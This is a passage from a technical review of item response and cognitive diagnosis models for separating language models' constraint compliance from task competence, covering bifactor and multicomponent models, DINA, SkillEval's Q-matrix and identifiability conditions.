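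Huang and colleagues also report that the two-trait conjunctive model has the best Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each parameter by an amount that grows with the sample size. Their published values correspond to a sample size of nine, although the study has dozens of combinations of model and setting. With a sample size of ten or more, the same likelihoods would give a one-trait model the best value, so the main evidence for a second trait is the held-out predictions.

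### A general trait plus a compliance trait

Compliance and competence probably both improve as models get larger and better trained. A bifactor model uses a general trait $\theta_G$, which affects every item, to represent what they share. It adds specific traits that each affect only one group of items. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) traces the bifactor model to Holzinger and Swineford in 1937 and adapts it to language models.

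For constrained prompts, an analyst could let the general trait affect both answers and constraint checks, and let a specific compliance trait $\theta_S$ affect only the constraint checks:

$$P(\text{constraint met}) = \sigma(a_{jG}\,\theta_{iG} + a_{jS}\,\theta_{iS} - d_j)$$

The formula is compensatory, so high general ability can make up for a low compliance trait. The bifactor model assumes that $\theta_G$ and $\theta_S$ are uncorrelated, so the compliance trait measures how much better or worse a language model complies than its general ability would predict.

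For example, suppose compliance ability has a correlation of 0.6 with general ability, and two models both have compliance 1.5. One has general ability 2 and the other 0. With all traits scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the specific trait is

$$\theta_S = \frac{\theta_C - 0.6\,\theta_G}{\sqrt{1-0.6^2}}$$

This gives 0.375 for the first model and 1.875 for the second, although both meet constraints equally often. The specific trait would suit a researcher who wants to know whether a training method improved compliance beyond its effect on general ability, while a developer choosing a model to produce valid JSON needs the combined value.

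*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a bifactor model for AI benchmarks, with one specific trait per benchmark, but cautions that real capabilities are unlikely to be uncorrelated. The bifactor model assumes zero correlation in order to divide up the variance, and a good fit does not show that an AI model has a separate mechanism for compliance.

### Explaining difficulty by features

The models so far divide ability. Fischer's linear logistic test model, from 1973, divides difficulty instead. It is a Rasch model in which each item's difficulty is a weighted sum of feature effects:

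$$\beta_j = \sum_k q_{jk}\,\eta_k + c$$

Here $q_{jk}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in item $j$, $\eta_k$ is the difficulty that one unit of the feature adds, and $c$ is a constant. Fischer originally wanted to explain a question's difficulty by the mental operations it requires. For a constrained prompt, the features can be the task and the constraint, so the difficulty is $\tau_t + \kappa_c$, where $\tau_t$ is the effect of task $t$ and $\kappa_c$ is the effect of constraint $c$.

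Pairing each of 20 tasks with each of 10 constraints gives 200 items. The Rasch model estimates a separate difficulty for each item, while the linear logistic model estimates about 30 effects and can also predict the difficulty of untested pairings.

The linear logistic model therefore splits difficulty into parts, which the Rasch model can't do, but it still assigns each language model only one ability.

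Fischer's formula has no error term, so two items with the same features must have the same difficulty. The wording effects that Zhan and colleagues found make this unrealistic for constraints. An analyst can code the wording as another feature or add a residual $\epsilon_j$ for each item, as later versions of the model do.

### How much features explained in MMLU

An audit of the MMLU benchmark shows that such features may capture little of an item's difficulty. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to the answers that 1,000 open-weight language models gave to MMLU's 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They then regressed the estimated difficulties on nine features of the question text, including the length of its chain of reasoning operations, the share of named entities and the use of negation.

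The nine features explained 3.57% of the variance in difficulty. The next table shows the percentage that different predictors explained in cross-validation, which tests a regression on questions not used to fit it. STEM covers the science, technology, engineering and mathematics subjects.

| Predictors | All questions | STEM | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Nine text features | 3.3 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
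| Text features and answer-option features | 8.1 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| Subject label only | 13.5 | 12.5 | 12.0 |
| Sentence encoder | 12.7 | 13.3 | 11.1 |

The features predict difficulty poorly because they miss most of what makes a question hard, such as whether models have learned the fact it asks for. Noise in the difficulty estimates does not explain the poor predictions. When Paquin and Jain fitted two random halves of the model population separately, the two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.992.

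The sentence encoder is a small language model that turns the question and its options into a list of numbers. Paquin and Jain treat its result as an upper limit on what anyone could predict from the text, but a stronger encoder might predict more.

They also conclude that MMLU mainly measures factual retrieval rather than reasoning, but their features explain too little of the difficulty to support that conclusion alone. The audit also fitted separate abilities for STEM and other subjects, which had a correlation of 0.965, so most models that are good at one are good at the other.

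The 14,042 questions provide far fewer independent observations than their number suggests, because questions from the same subject share topics and authors. When Paquin and Jain accounted for this with their strictest method, the joint test of whether the features work differently in STEM had a p-value of 0.060. Only one of the nine individual differences, for named entities, remained significant. The 1,000 models also overlap heavily, with 869 distinct checkpoints from 50 combinations of base family and size.

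The regression treats the estimated difficulties as if they were known exactly. Paquin and Jain tried to estimate the feature effects inside the response model, as Fischer's approach does, with a residual for each question. The attempt failed. The residuals were more than twice as spread out as the difficulties, and two effects changed sign when the fitting ran longer. A free residual for every question can absorb variation that the features would otherwise explain.

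Developers of instruction-following benchmarks can attach the same constraint to many randomly chosen tasks, so the constraint's average effect does not depend on which tasks it happened to appear with. This is an advantage over MMLU, where the features of each question are tied to its content.

### Separate marks for separate parts

A single mark for "correct and compliant" does not record which part failed. Under the conjunctive model, A and B from the earlier example would produce the following outcomes.

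| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and compliant | 23.7% | 38.7% |
| Compliant but wrong | 64.4% | 23.5% |
| Correct but not compliant | 3.2% | 23.5% |
| Neither | 8.7% | 14.3% |

The single mark records only the first row. A model with A's traits reversed, compliance −1 and competence 2, would also pass 23.7% of the time, so the mark could not distinguish the two models on these items. Separate marks would show that A mostly fails the task and the reversed model mostly fails the constraint. Each mark can then have its own Rasch model, with one trait and one difficulty, so the analyst no longer has to infer both traits from the product of two pass probabilities.

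Susan Embretson, then publishing as Susan Whitely, developed this idea for human tests in 1980. Her multicomponent latent trait model is a conjunctive model whose factors represent stages of solving a problem. Embretson and Yang (2006) argue in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks* that a compensatory model is wrong for such stages because skill at a later stage can't repair a mistake at an earlier one.

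Whitely gave people verbal analogies to solve, and later gave them two subtasks made from the same analogies. In one, they saw each analogy without answer options and had to state the rule behind it. In the other, they received the correct rule and had to choose the answer, so someone who had failed to find the rule could still show skill at applying it.

A language model version would run each prompt in three forms. The task without constraints would measure competence. Asking the model to rewrite a finished answer under the constraint, as in the second version of IFBench, would measure compliance. The full prompt would show how the two combine. This separates competence from compliance better than scoring one response for both, because a model that can't solve the problem is still given a proper answer to rewrite. Two scores on the same response may also depend on each other in ways that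 the traits don't explain.

The full model has two linking parameters:

$$P(\text{full item passed}) = \alpha\,P_C P_T + g\,(1-P_C P_T)$$

$P_C$ and $P_T$ are the chances of passing the two subtasks, $\alpha$ is the chance of passing the full item after passing both, and $g$ is the chance of passing it after failing at least one. The plain conjunctive model assumes $\alpha = 1$ and $g = 0$. If $\alpha$ were 0.8 and $g$ were 0, B's success rate would fall from 0.39 to 0.31.

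An $\alpha$ below 1 could mean that the task and constraint interfere with each other. It could also come from regression to the mean, as with SustainScore.

Embretson later applied Fischer's formula to each component separately, so that one set of features explains the difficulty of the first stage and another explains the difficulty of the second. For constrained prompts, constraint features would determine $b_{jC}$ and task features $b_{jT}$. *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis* extends the approach to tests whose items require different components, which would suit benchmarks that attach different constraints to different prompts.

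Researchers have sometimes recovered two components from total scores alone. In 1995, Embretson separated working memory from general control processes this way on an abstract reasoning test. Earlier studies had found that the number and level of rules in a problem strongly predicted its difficulty, and this finding substituted for subtask data. Embretson and Yang describe using total scores alone as more exploratory. There is little reason to rely on total scores alone if a benchmark already stores a result for every constraint.

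### When tasks and constraints interfere

Interference means that a constraint is harder to meet on some tasks than on others. If harder tasks reduce the log-odds of compliance by the same amount for every constraint and model, the analyst can add a task effect to the difficulty of each constraint check. Otherwise, the analyst needs an interaction term.

Some interactions are specific to one pairing of task and constraint, such as an all-lowercase rule on a physics problem. The difficulty of the check then becomes $\tau_t + \kappa_c + \delta_{tc}$, where $\delta_{tc}$ is the extra difficulty of that pairing. The difficulty is no longer Fischer's simple sum, but the compliance trait is unchanged because the extra difficulty is the same for every model.

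The trait itself is in trouble if interference varies between models:

$$P(\text{constraint met}) = \sigma(\theta_{iC} - \kappa_c - \lambda_i\,\tau_t)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ sets how much model $i$'s compliance falls as the task gets harder. In Fu and colleagues' results on math problems, Qwen3-32B complied more often than OlympicCoder-32B on GSM8K but less often on AIME, though the mix of constraints may explain part of the reversal.

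With such a term, $\theta_{iC}$ measures compliance on a task whose difficulty the analyst has coded as 0, rather than compliance in general. Qwen3-32B would rank first if the zero were set at GSM8K, and OlympicCoder-32B would rank first if it were set at AIME. An analyst who ranks models by compliance therefore has to specify the task difficulty or the mix of tasks being averaged. Alternatively, the analyst can treat $\lambda_i$ as a second compliance trait, the ability to keep to constraints as tasks get harder.

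Interactions can also be artifacts of scoring. In the conjunctive model above, raising competence from −1 to 0 increases the log-odds of a joint pass by 0.93 for a language model with compliance 2, but by 0.69 for one with compliance −1. An additive model would need an interaction term to fit this difference, even though neither part of the task interferes with the other. Marking the two parts separately avoids the problem, because each trait then affects only its own mark.

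Paquin and Jain found a similar artifact in MMLU's STEM questions. They measured how steeply each model's accuracy fell as questions required longer chains of reasoning. The slopes correlated with ability at −0.772, which seemed to show that accuracy fell more steeply for stronger models. But simulated data with no such interaction produced a correlation of −0.899. Weak models already score close to the 25% they would get by guessing, so their accuracy has little room to fall.

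They then estimated the interaction with a response model that allows for guessing. An increase of one standard deviation in reasoning depth lowered the log-odds of success by 0.300 for a model of average ability and by 0.386 for a model one standard deviation above average. A study of interference in compliance also needs to allow for guessing if models can meet some constraints by chance, such as a ban on commas in a very short answer.

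## Cognitive diagnosis models and the Q-matrix

Cognitive diagnosis models (CDMs) estimate which of several named skills a test taker has. In their classic form, each skill is either present or absent, whereas an item response model places test takers on a continuous scale. CDMs need a Q-matrix, a table of the skills each item requires. For constrained prompts, an analyst could treat compliance and task competence as separate skills. The CDM would then estimate whether each language model has both, one or neither.

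A CDM's results depend heavily on the Q-matrix. If the matrix links a prompt to the wrong skills, the CDM attributes failures to the wrong cause.

### The DINA model

The best-known CDM is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions* (Junker and Sijtsma, 2001) describes its properties. DINA is conjunctive, so a test taker needs every skill an item requires. A minimal test of compliance and task competence could have three items.

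| Item | Needs compliance | Needs task competence |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task with a word limit | 1 | 0 |
| Hard problem with no constraints | 0 | 1 |
| Hard problem with a word limit, passed only if the answer is correct and within the limit | 1 | 1 |

Let $q_{jk}$ be the entry for item $j$ and skill $k$, and let $\alpha_{ik}$ be 1 if language model $i$ has skill $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal response is what the model would do if it never made a careless mistake or got lucky:

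$$\eta_{ij} = \prod_k \alpha_{ik}^{\,q_{jk}}$$

A skill that the item doesn't require has an exponent of 0, so it doesn't affect the product. The ideal response is therefore 1 if the model has every required skill and 0 otherwise.

Real responses are noisier, so DINA gives each item two error rates. The slip rate $s_j$ is the chance of failing despite having every required skill. The guess rate $g_j$ is the chance of passing despite lacking at least one:

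$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = (1-s_j)^{\eta_{ij}}\; g_j^{\,1-\eta_{ij}}$$

Suppose all three items have a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, and a language model passes the first item but fails the other two. If the four possible skill profiles were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities.

| Profile | Chance of this result | Probability of the profile after the result |
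|---|---|---|
| Both skills | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 1.2% |
| Compliance only | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 | 79.0% |
| Task competence only | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 2.2% |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 17.6% |

The probability that the model has the compliance skill is about 80%. Its failure on the third item barely lowers this probability, because a lack of task competence already explains the failure. Junker and Sijtsma show that, in general, a response to an item changes the odds that a test taker has a skill only if the test taker has all the other skills the item requires.

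The third item would be of little use alone, like any single mark for both parts, because a failure would leave each of the three profiles that lack a skill with the same probability, 32%.

A mistake in the Q-matrix can reverse the diagnosis. If the analyst forgets that the third item needs task competence and links it only to compliance, the same three responses lower the probability of compliance from 80% to 36%. The CDM then treats the model's inability to solve the problem as a failure to follow the word limit.

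The names "slip" and "guess" can also be misleading. Junker and Sijtsma warn that real slips and guesses may be less important reasons for unexpected results than a badly worded task, a wrong Q-matrix or a different way of solving the problem. On a constrained prompt, an overly strict checker would raise the slip rate, and a constraint that models can meet by chance would have a higher guess rate.

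### DINO and G-DINA

DINO replaces "and" with "or", so any one of the required skills is enough, as *Consistency Theory of General Nonparametric Classification Methods in Cognitive Diagnosis* explains. This would suit a problem that can be solved in two ways, but it makes little sense for a prompt that requires an answer to be both correct and within a word limit.

G-DINA, which de la Torre published in 2011, lets each combination of skills have its own chance of success. For an item that needs compliance (C) and task competence (T), the formula is

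$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \delta_0 + \delta_C\,\alpha_{iC} + \delta_T\,\alpha_{iT} + \delta_{CT}\,\alpha_{iC}\,\alpha_{iT}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the chance of success with neither skill, $\delta_C$ and $\delta_T$ are the gains from having one skill alone, and $\delta_{CT}$ is the extra gain or loss from having both. If $\delta_C$ and $\delta_T$ are 0, the formula becomes DINA. If $\delta_C = \delta_T = -\delta_{CT}$, it becomes DINO, as the tutorial *G-DINA model* shows. This flexibility requires more parameters. An item with five required skills has 32 parameters under G-DINA and two under DINA or DINO, according to *Comparison among cognitive diagnostic models*.

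Two items show how language model data can depart from both simple rules. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) grouped models by which of an item's two linked skills they had, then compared the groups' accuracy. The first item is a puzzle about people trading books, linked to tracking events in order and tracking the traded objects. The second is an IFEval prompt linked to word count constraints and adapting dialogue to Urdu. The last column is $\delta_{CT}$, calculated from the other four columns with the two skills in place of C and T.

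| Item | Neither skill | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book-trading puzzle | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.74 | +0.29 |
| IFEval prompt | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.93 | −0.34 |

The puzzle is roughly conjunctive, although each skill alone doubles or triples the chance of success. DINA would set the first three numbers equal.

Arda and colleagues say that either skill suffices for the IFEval prompt. But the Urdu skill alone gives only a 42% chance, and adding it to the word count skill doesn't help. A simpler explanation is that the prompt mainly needs the word count skill, and models with the Urdu skill are often somewhat better in other ways. In that case the Q-matrix has one skill too many for this prompt, and the negative interaction is a side effect.

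### Compliance as a matter of degree

A single yes-or-no compliance skill can't explain IFEval scores. Under DINA, all models with the skill would have the same expected score, and all models without it would share a lower one. But PaLM 2 S, GPT-4 and Sarvam-105B-1711 scored about 43%, 77% and 96.5% on IFEval's 541 prompts. If results on different prompts are independent once the skill is known, each score has a standard error of at most 2.2 points, so two expected scores can't produce three results this far apart.

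An analyst could instead define one yes-or-no skill for each constraint type and measure a model's overall compliance as the number of types it has mastered. A yes-or-no skill is more plausible for a habit such as leaving out commas than for hitting an exact word count, which a model may manage in short answers but miss in long ones.

Evidence from DINA fits does not favor all-or-nothing skills either. Junker and Sijtsma analyzed 417 children's answers to nine reasoning tasks, using a Q-matrix of six skills. A Rasch model fitted six of the tasks well. The DINA estimates of slip and guess rates mostly stayed close to the values assumed before seeing the data, which suggests that the six skills predicted the answers poorly. Junker and Sijtsma still see a use for CDMs, because a teacher cannot tell from a ranking by total score which skill a child lacks.

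Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, found something similar with language models. They fitted DINA with 28 skills to 2,765 models' answers to 903 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Models that supposedly had every skill a problem required failed it about half the time on average, while models that lacked at least one passed 15% of the time.

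If a model fails half the time on tasks that need a skill, that looks more like partial ability than mastery. The skills may also have been too broad, or the Q-matrix incomplete. Liu and colleagues compare models by their estimated probability of having each skill, which they consider more stable than the yes-or-no classification.

Neural cognitive diagnosis, which Fei Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, drops the yes-or-no assumption. Each model gets a mastery value between 0 and 1 for each skill, and each item gets a difficulty for each skill. The version that Arda and colleagues use is

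$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \sigma\big(f(a_j\,(\boldsymbol{\theta}_i-\mathbf{d}_j)\odot \mathbf{q}_j)\big)$$

For each skill, the formula subtracts the item's difficulty in $\mathbf{d}_j$ from the model's mastery in $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$ and multiplies the difference by the item's discrimination $a_j$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, so the row $\mathbf{q}_j$ of the Q-matrix sets the difference to 0 for every skill the item doesn't require. With a mastery of 0.8, a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 0.5, a required skill contributes 0.15. A small neural network $f$ then combines the contributions, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

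All the network's weights are zero or positive, so more mastery of a skill can never lower the predicted chance of success. Apart from this restriction, the network learns from the data how skills combine, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between an "and" rule and an "or" rule.

The mastery values are harder to interpret than those in DINA. The formula compares mastery with difficulties that the analyst also has to estimate, so a compliance value of 0.7 does not mean that the model meets 70% of constraints. Arda and colleagues note that mastery alone does not determine a model's expected accuracy on the skill's items.

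### Building the Q-matrix

Experts have traditionally filled in Q-matrices by hand, which *Curriculum Brain* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to using CDMs at scale. Some language model studies still use expert-defined Q-matrices, including *From Scores to Skills* (2025), which evaluates financial language models. For benchmarks with thousands of items, researchers have turned to automatic methods, and the three studies in the next table use different ones. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) keeps experts in the process.

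| Study | Models | Items | Skills | Source of the Q-matrix | Mastery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903 | 28 | Text similarity, then corrections based on the models' answers | Yes or no |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 | 2,599 | 35 | Language model, with expert review | Graded |
| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 | Language model, then automatic clustering | Graded |

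Liu and colleagues turned each problem and its solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They grouped similar problems into 28 clusters, treated each cluster as a skill, and used a language model to help name it. This initial Q-matrix links each problem to exactly one skill. The fitting procedure starts with a 90% probability that each entry is right and changes the entry if the 2,765 models' answers provide enough evidence against it.

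One problem asks for the smallest distance between the origin and a curve. The text-based Q-matrix linked it only to "Range of Functions". Refining the matrix with the answers added "Solve Equations", which the solution does require. A similar method might detect that a prompt meant to test only formatting also depends on task competence, as long as the test includes other items that measure competence.

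Twenty-eight yes-or-no skills allow $2^{28}$ profiles, or about 268 million, so fitting them takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues avoid listing every profile by updating one skill of one model at a time. In simulations with 15 or 30 skills, the procedure recovered at least 95% of the Q-matrix's entries in every setting. However, DINA itself generated the simulated answers, with slip rates of 0.2 or 0.3. The slip rate in the real data was about a half, so the simulations don't show how well the method works at that rate.

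Ranking the models by their average mastery across the 28 skills gave nearly the same order as ranking them by plain accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The skill profiles may still be useful for comparing skills within a model.

Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to list the abilities each mathematics question requires, organized the results into 35 abilities and had experts revise the list. The language model then linked each question to abilities, and experts checked a random 10% of the links. The study used data from three benchmarks and a neural CDM.

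Their Q-matrix links none of the 2,599 mathematics questions to "Procedure Execution", defined as carrying out algorithms or computational steps accurately, or to "Procedure Construction". It links 1,610 of them to "Synthesis and Evaluation", which covers combining ideas and judging solutions. It is hard to believe that most mathematics questions require judging solutions but none requires accurate computation. Spot checks of individual links would not easily reveal this problem, because no single link is obviously wrong.

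As evidence of validity, Zhang and colleagues report that 18 of the 35 abilities correlate at more than 0.7 with accuracy on the linked items in at least two of the three benchmarks. But the ability estimates are fitted to accuracy on those same items. The correlations were weak mainly for abilities with fewer than ten items.

A more independent test compares estimates from different benchmarks. Of the 19 abilities with enough items in all three, 14 had correlations above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks. Differences in the models' general mathematical skill would produce such correlations even if the 35 abilities were meaningless, and Zhang and colleagues don't control for overall accuracy. With only 41 models, such a control would be imprecise.

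Neither mathematics study measures compliance, because the skills they define don't include meeting a length limit or even putting the final answer in the required format. A correct solution that the grader can't parse therefore counts as a slip or as a lack of mathematical skill.

### How SkillEval works

Arda and colleagues introduced the SkillEval framework in October 2026, and theirs is the only one of these studies whose data include IFEval. The other benchmarks are MATH, BBH (a collection of reasoning puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (long stories that require several steps of reasoning). Together the five provide 36 million results.

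Arda and colleagues gave each item's text to GPT-4o-mini and asked for two to four skills the item requires. This produced 13,276 different skill descriptions, many of which meant nearly the same thing. An automatic procedure grouped descriptions with similar meanings into 100 clusters, which became the columns of the Q-matrix. After merging, each item has an average of 1.5 skills.

A second small network predicts each item's difficulty and discrimination from its text. This lets SkillEval make predictions for items that no model has answered yet, which a standard two-parameter model can't do. But when the items were known and only some results were missing, the two-parameter model did better despite having a single ability, with an AUC of 0.862 compared with 0.817 for SkillEval. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen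 failure.

The result means that SkillEval's predictive accuracy is not evidence for 100 separate skills. It doesn't prove that one ability is enough, because the two-parameter model also estimates each item's difficulty directly instead of predicting it from text.

SkillEval used profiles to choose a model for each of 1,905 held-out questions. The chosen models answered 65.7% correctly, compared with 61.6% for always using the model with the best training accuracy. The profiles also allow new models to be tested with fewer questions. With 20 questions chosen according to a model's earlier answers, SkillEval estimated benchmark scores about as accurately as with 100 random questions.

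To check the Q-matrix, Arda and colleagues showed three engineering graduates 780 skill-question pairs and asked whether each question required its paired skill. The majority said yes for 652 pairs (83.6%). The annotators agreed fairly well, with a mean kappa of 0.715, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

So a majority of annotators judged roughly one link in six to be wrong. The check also could not find missing links, because the annotators only judged skills that the Q-matrix already contained. In the DINA example above, a missing link made a failure on a hard problem look like a failure of compliance. With only 1.5 skills per item, missing links could well be common.

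The labels also depend on what the language model is given. When Arda and colleagues repeated the labeling for mathematics and science questions with the solutions included, the wording of the new labels had an overlap of only 0.37 with the labels made without solutions, compared with 0.73 between two runs without solutions. A second language model, used as a judge, showed no overall preference between the labels made with and without solutions.

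### Stability and validity

Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval five times from different random starting points. The 3,811 models' scores on each skill had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. The same comparison gave about 0 for IRTNet, a neural item response model that Chen and colleagues published in 2025.

IRTNet gives each language model hundreds of latent traits but has no Q-matrix to tie particular traits to particular items, so trait 7 in one run may have no counterpart in the next. Even after Arda and colleagues rotated the results of one run to match another as closely as possible, the correlations rose only to between 0.10 and 0.43.

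The contrast is large, but it is evidence for using a fixed Q-matrix rather than for cognitive diagnosis itself. SkillEval uses the same Q-matrix in every run, so it always measures each skill with the same items. A multidimensional item response model with the same Q-matrix might be just as stable.

Stability also doesn't establish that a skill measures what its name suggests. Renaming "Word Count Constraints" as "Creative Writing" would not change the 0.96. Even a Q-matrix that linked items to skills at random might give stable estimates if it stayed the same between runs, so a shuffled Q-matrix would be a useful comparison.

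Predicting new results is a better test. Arda and colleagues correlated each model's mastery values with its accuracy on held-out items for the same skills. They calculated the correlation across skills separately for each model, and the average was 0.73. Such a correlation can be high simply because nearly all models score higher on the same skills.

For each of the 41 skills with at least ten held-out items, a stricter test in an appendix checks whether mastery still predicts accuracy among models with similar scores elsewhere. The table shows the average partial correlation, which is the correlation left after removing the effect of those other scores. As a control, the researchers shuffled the links between held-out items and skills within each benchmark.

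| Scores held constant | Correlation with real links | Correlation with shuffled links |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not reported |

Well over half of the first correlation remains when the skills are assigned to the wrong items, so it mostly reflects which benchmark the items come from. The second row is evidence that the skills contain some information beyond benchmark scores, but almost none of it remains once the analysis accounts for the benchmarks' own subtasks. A developer who has the 38 subtask scores would therefore learn little more from the mastery values about how models differ on these skills.

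### Compliance in SkillEval

The clearest result about instruction following comes from 81 pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. For skills that draw most of their items from IFEval, mastery was on average 0.126 higher in the instruction-tuned versions, and the difference was positive for every model family. Across all 100 skills, 38 rose and 36 fell by more than 0.01. After correction for multiple testing, 14 differences were statistically significant. Of these, 11 were increases, mostly in instruction-following skills.

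We would expect this result if the skills measured compliance, but other causes would produce it too. An instruction-tuned model may pass more IFEval checks because it stops when its answer is complete, or because its usual layout suits the checking programs. A simple comparison of IFEval scores would probably also have favored the instruction-tuned models. The 0.126 is a difference in mastery, not a 12.6-point rise in the share of constraints met.

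SkillEval can't easily separate these causes because its compliance skills rarely occur outside IFEval. Thirteen of its 100 skills occur only in IFEval, more than are unique to any other benchmark. Estimates of these skills depend entirely on IFEval's prompts and checking programs, so a model that has learned to satisfy those programs looks the same as one that follows constraints in general.

The largest skill of this kind, "Word Count Constraints", has 418 items, and 414 of them come from IFEval, which is 77% of the 536 IFEval prompts in the data. One example is a request for a social media post about the hajj in all lowercase, using the word "story" at least twice, with no word count limit. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini excluded any label that would apply to more than 15% of a benchmark's items, which rules out a general skill such as "meeting stated constraints", but the clustering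 seems to have produced a similar skill under a narrower name.

Only four of the skill's items belong to other benchmarks, so SkillEval has almost no data on the same constraints attached to hard mathematics or science problems. It can't show whether compliance drops on harder tasks, or whether task competence can make up for weak compliance.

Arda and colleagues also trained SkillEval on only MATH, BBH and GPQA, then used it to choose a model for each IFEval prompt. The chosen models passed 41.0% of the time, slightly below the 43.7% from choosing at random and far below the 73.1% of the best single model. On MuSR, which resembles the puzzles in BBH, SkillEval matched the best single model.

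Missing skills explain only part of the failure on IFEval. Of the 62 skills linked to IFEval, 14 had no training items, but they affected only 23% of its prompts. The remaining prompts used skills that SkillEval had already estimated from other benchmarks, and those estimates apparently helped little. IFEval may depend on a compliance trait that the other benchmarks barely measure, or the network may be unable to estimate the difficulty of a type of prompt that wasn't in its training data, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

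A later study could avoid some of these problems by taking the constraints from IFEval's own records instead of asking a language model to identify them. IFEval already records which constraint types each prompt contains, because its checking programs require that information. Those records could fill in the compliance part of the Q-matrix, and experts could concentrate on the harder question of which tasks require knowledge or reasoning. Attaching the same constraints to problems from several benchmarks would then add items outside IFEval that measure the compliance skills.

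## Conditions under which compliance ability is identifiable

A latent trait model's parameters are identifiable if different values always imply different distributions of scores. If two sets of values imply the same distribution, no amount of data can show which set is right, although fitting software may still return one of them. Whether compliance ability is identifiable depends mostly on which items a test contains and how those items combine constraints with tasks.

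### Rotated traits

Even the Rasch model has a harmless identification problem. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty preserves the differences between them, so the predictions don't change. In the two-parameter model, doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts usually resolve both ambiguities by giving ability a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluated models rank in the same order under any such convention.

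With two traits, the order can change. In the compensatory model, the log-odds of success are $a_C\theta_C + a_T\theta_T - d$. Rotating the traits and the slopes by the same angle leaves this sum unchanged. One such rotation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta'_C\\ \theta'_T\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\ -0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta_C\\ \theta_T\end{pmatrix}$$

with the same matrix applied to each item's slopes. The table applies it to two models, A and B, and two items. The first number in each pair belongs to compliance and the second to task competence.

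| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, traits | 2, −1 | 0.4, −2.2 |
| Model B, traits | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, −0.1 |
| Item 1, slopes | 0.5, 1 | 1.1, 0.2 |
| Item 2, slopes | 0.5, 2 | 1.9, 0.8 |

For model A on item 1, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 0 before the rotation and 1.1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−2.2) = 0 after it. The other three sums also don't change, so both columns predict the same results. But A is more compliant than B in the first column and less compliant in the second.

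Standardizing the traits doesn't rule out rotation, because two uncorrelated traits with a standard deviation of 1 keep both properties when rotated. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the traits may correlate, any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, can transform them without changing the fit, as long as the slopes change to compensate.

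### Anchor items

The usual way to make the traits identifiable is to use information about which items depend on which traits, as *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) explains. An anchor item depends on only one trait, so its slope on the other trait is 0.

Suppose a matrix $H$ with entries $h_{11}, h_{12}, h_{21}, h_{22}$ transforms the slopes, and the traits change to compensate. A compliance anchor with slopes $(a, 0)$ becomes $(h_{11}a,\; h_{21}a)$, which is still a compliance anchor only if $h_{21} = 0$. A competence anchor with slopes $(0, b)$ becomes $(h_{12}b,\; h_{22}b)$, so $h_{12}$ must also be 0. Each trait can then only be rescaled or flipped in sign. Setting both standard deviations to 1 fixes the scales, and requiring positive anchor slopes fixes the signs. The correlation between the traits stays free, so the analyst can estimate it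 from the data.

Fewer zero slopes are enough if the traits are uncorrelated. *A semiparametric approach to mixed outcome latent variable models* (2014) gives the number as $K(K-1)/2$ for $K$ traits, which is one for two traits. But compliance and competence probably correlate, so a test needs anchors of both kinds.

*Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2017) proves when a trait is identifiable in compensatory models as the numbers of test takers and items both grow. Items belong to the same type if they depend on the same set of traits, and a type counts only if its share of the test does not shrink to zero as items are added. A trait is identifiable exactly when it is the only trait shared by all the types that measure it. If half the items measure only trait 1 and half measure both traits, trait 1 is identifiable, but trait 2 is not, even with infinitely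 many items, because every item that measures trait 2 also measures trait 1.

This affects an obvious design for a compliance test, which combines ordinary math problems with math problems that have constraints. If the constrained items depend on both traits, competence has anchors and compliance has none. The analyst can replace $\theta_C$ with $\theta_C + k\theta_T$ for any $k$ and subtract $k\,a_C$ from each constrained item's competence slope:

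$$a_C(\theta_C + k\theta_T) + (a_T - k\,a_C)\,\theta_T = a_C\theta_C + a_T\theta_T$$

The data can't show how much of a strong model's success on the constrained problems comes from compliance.

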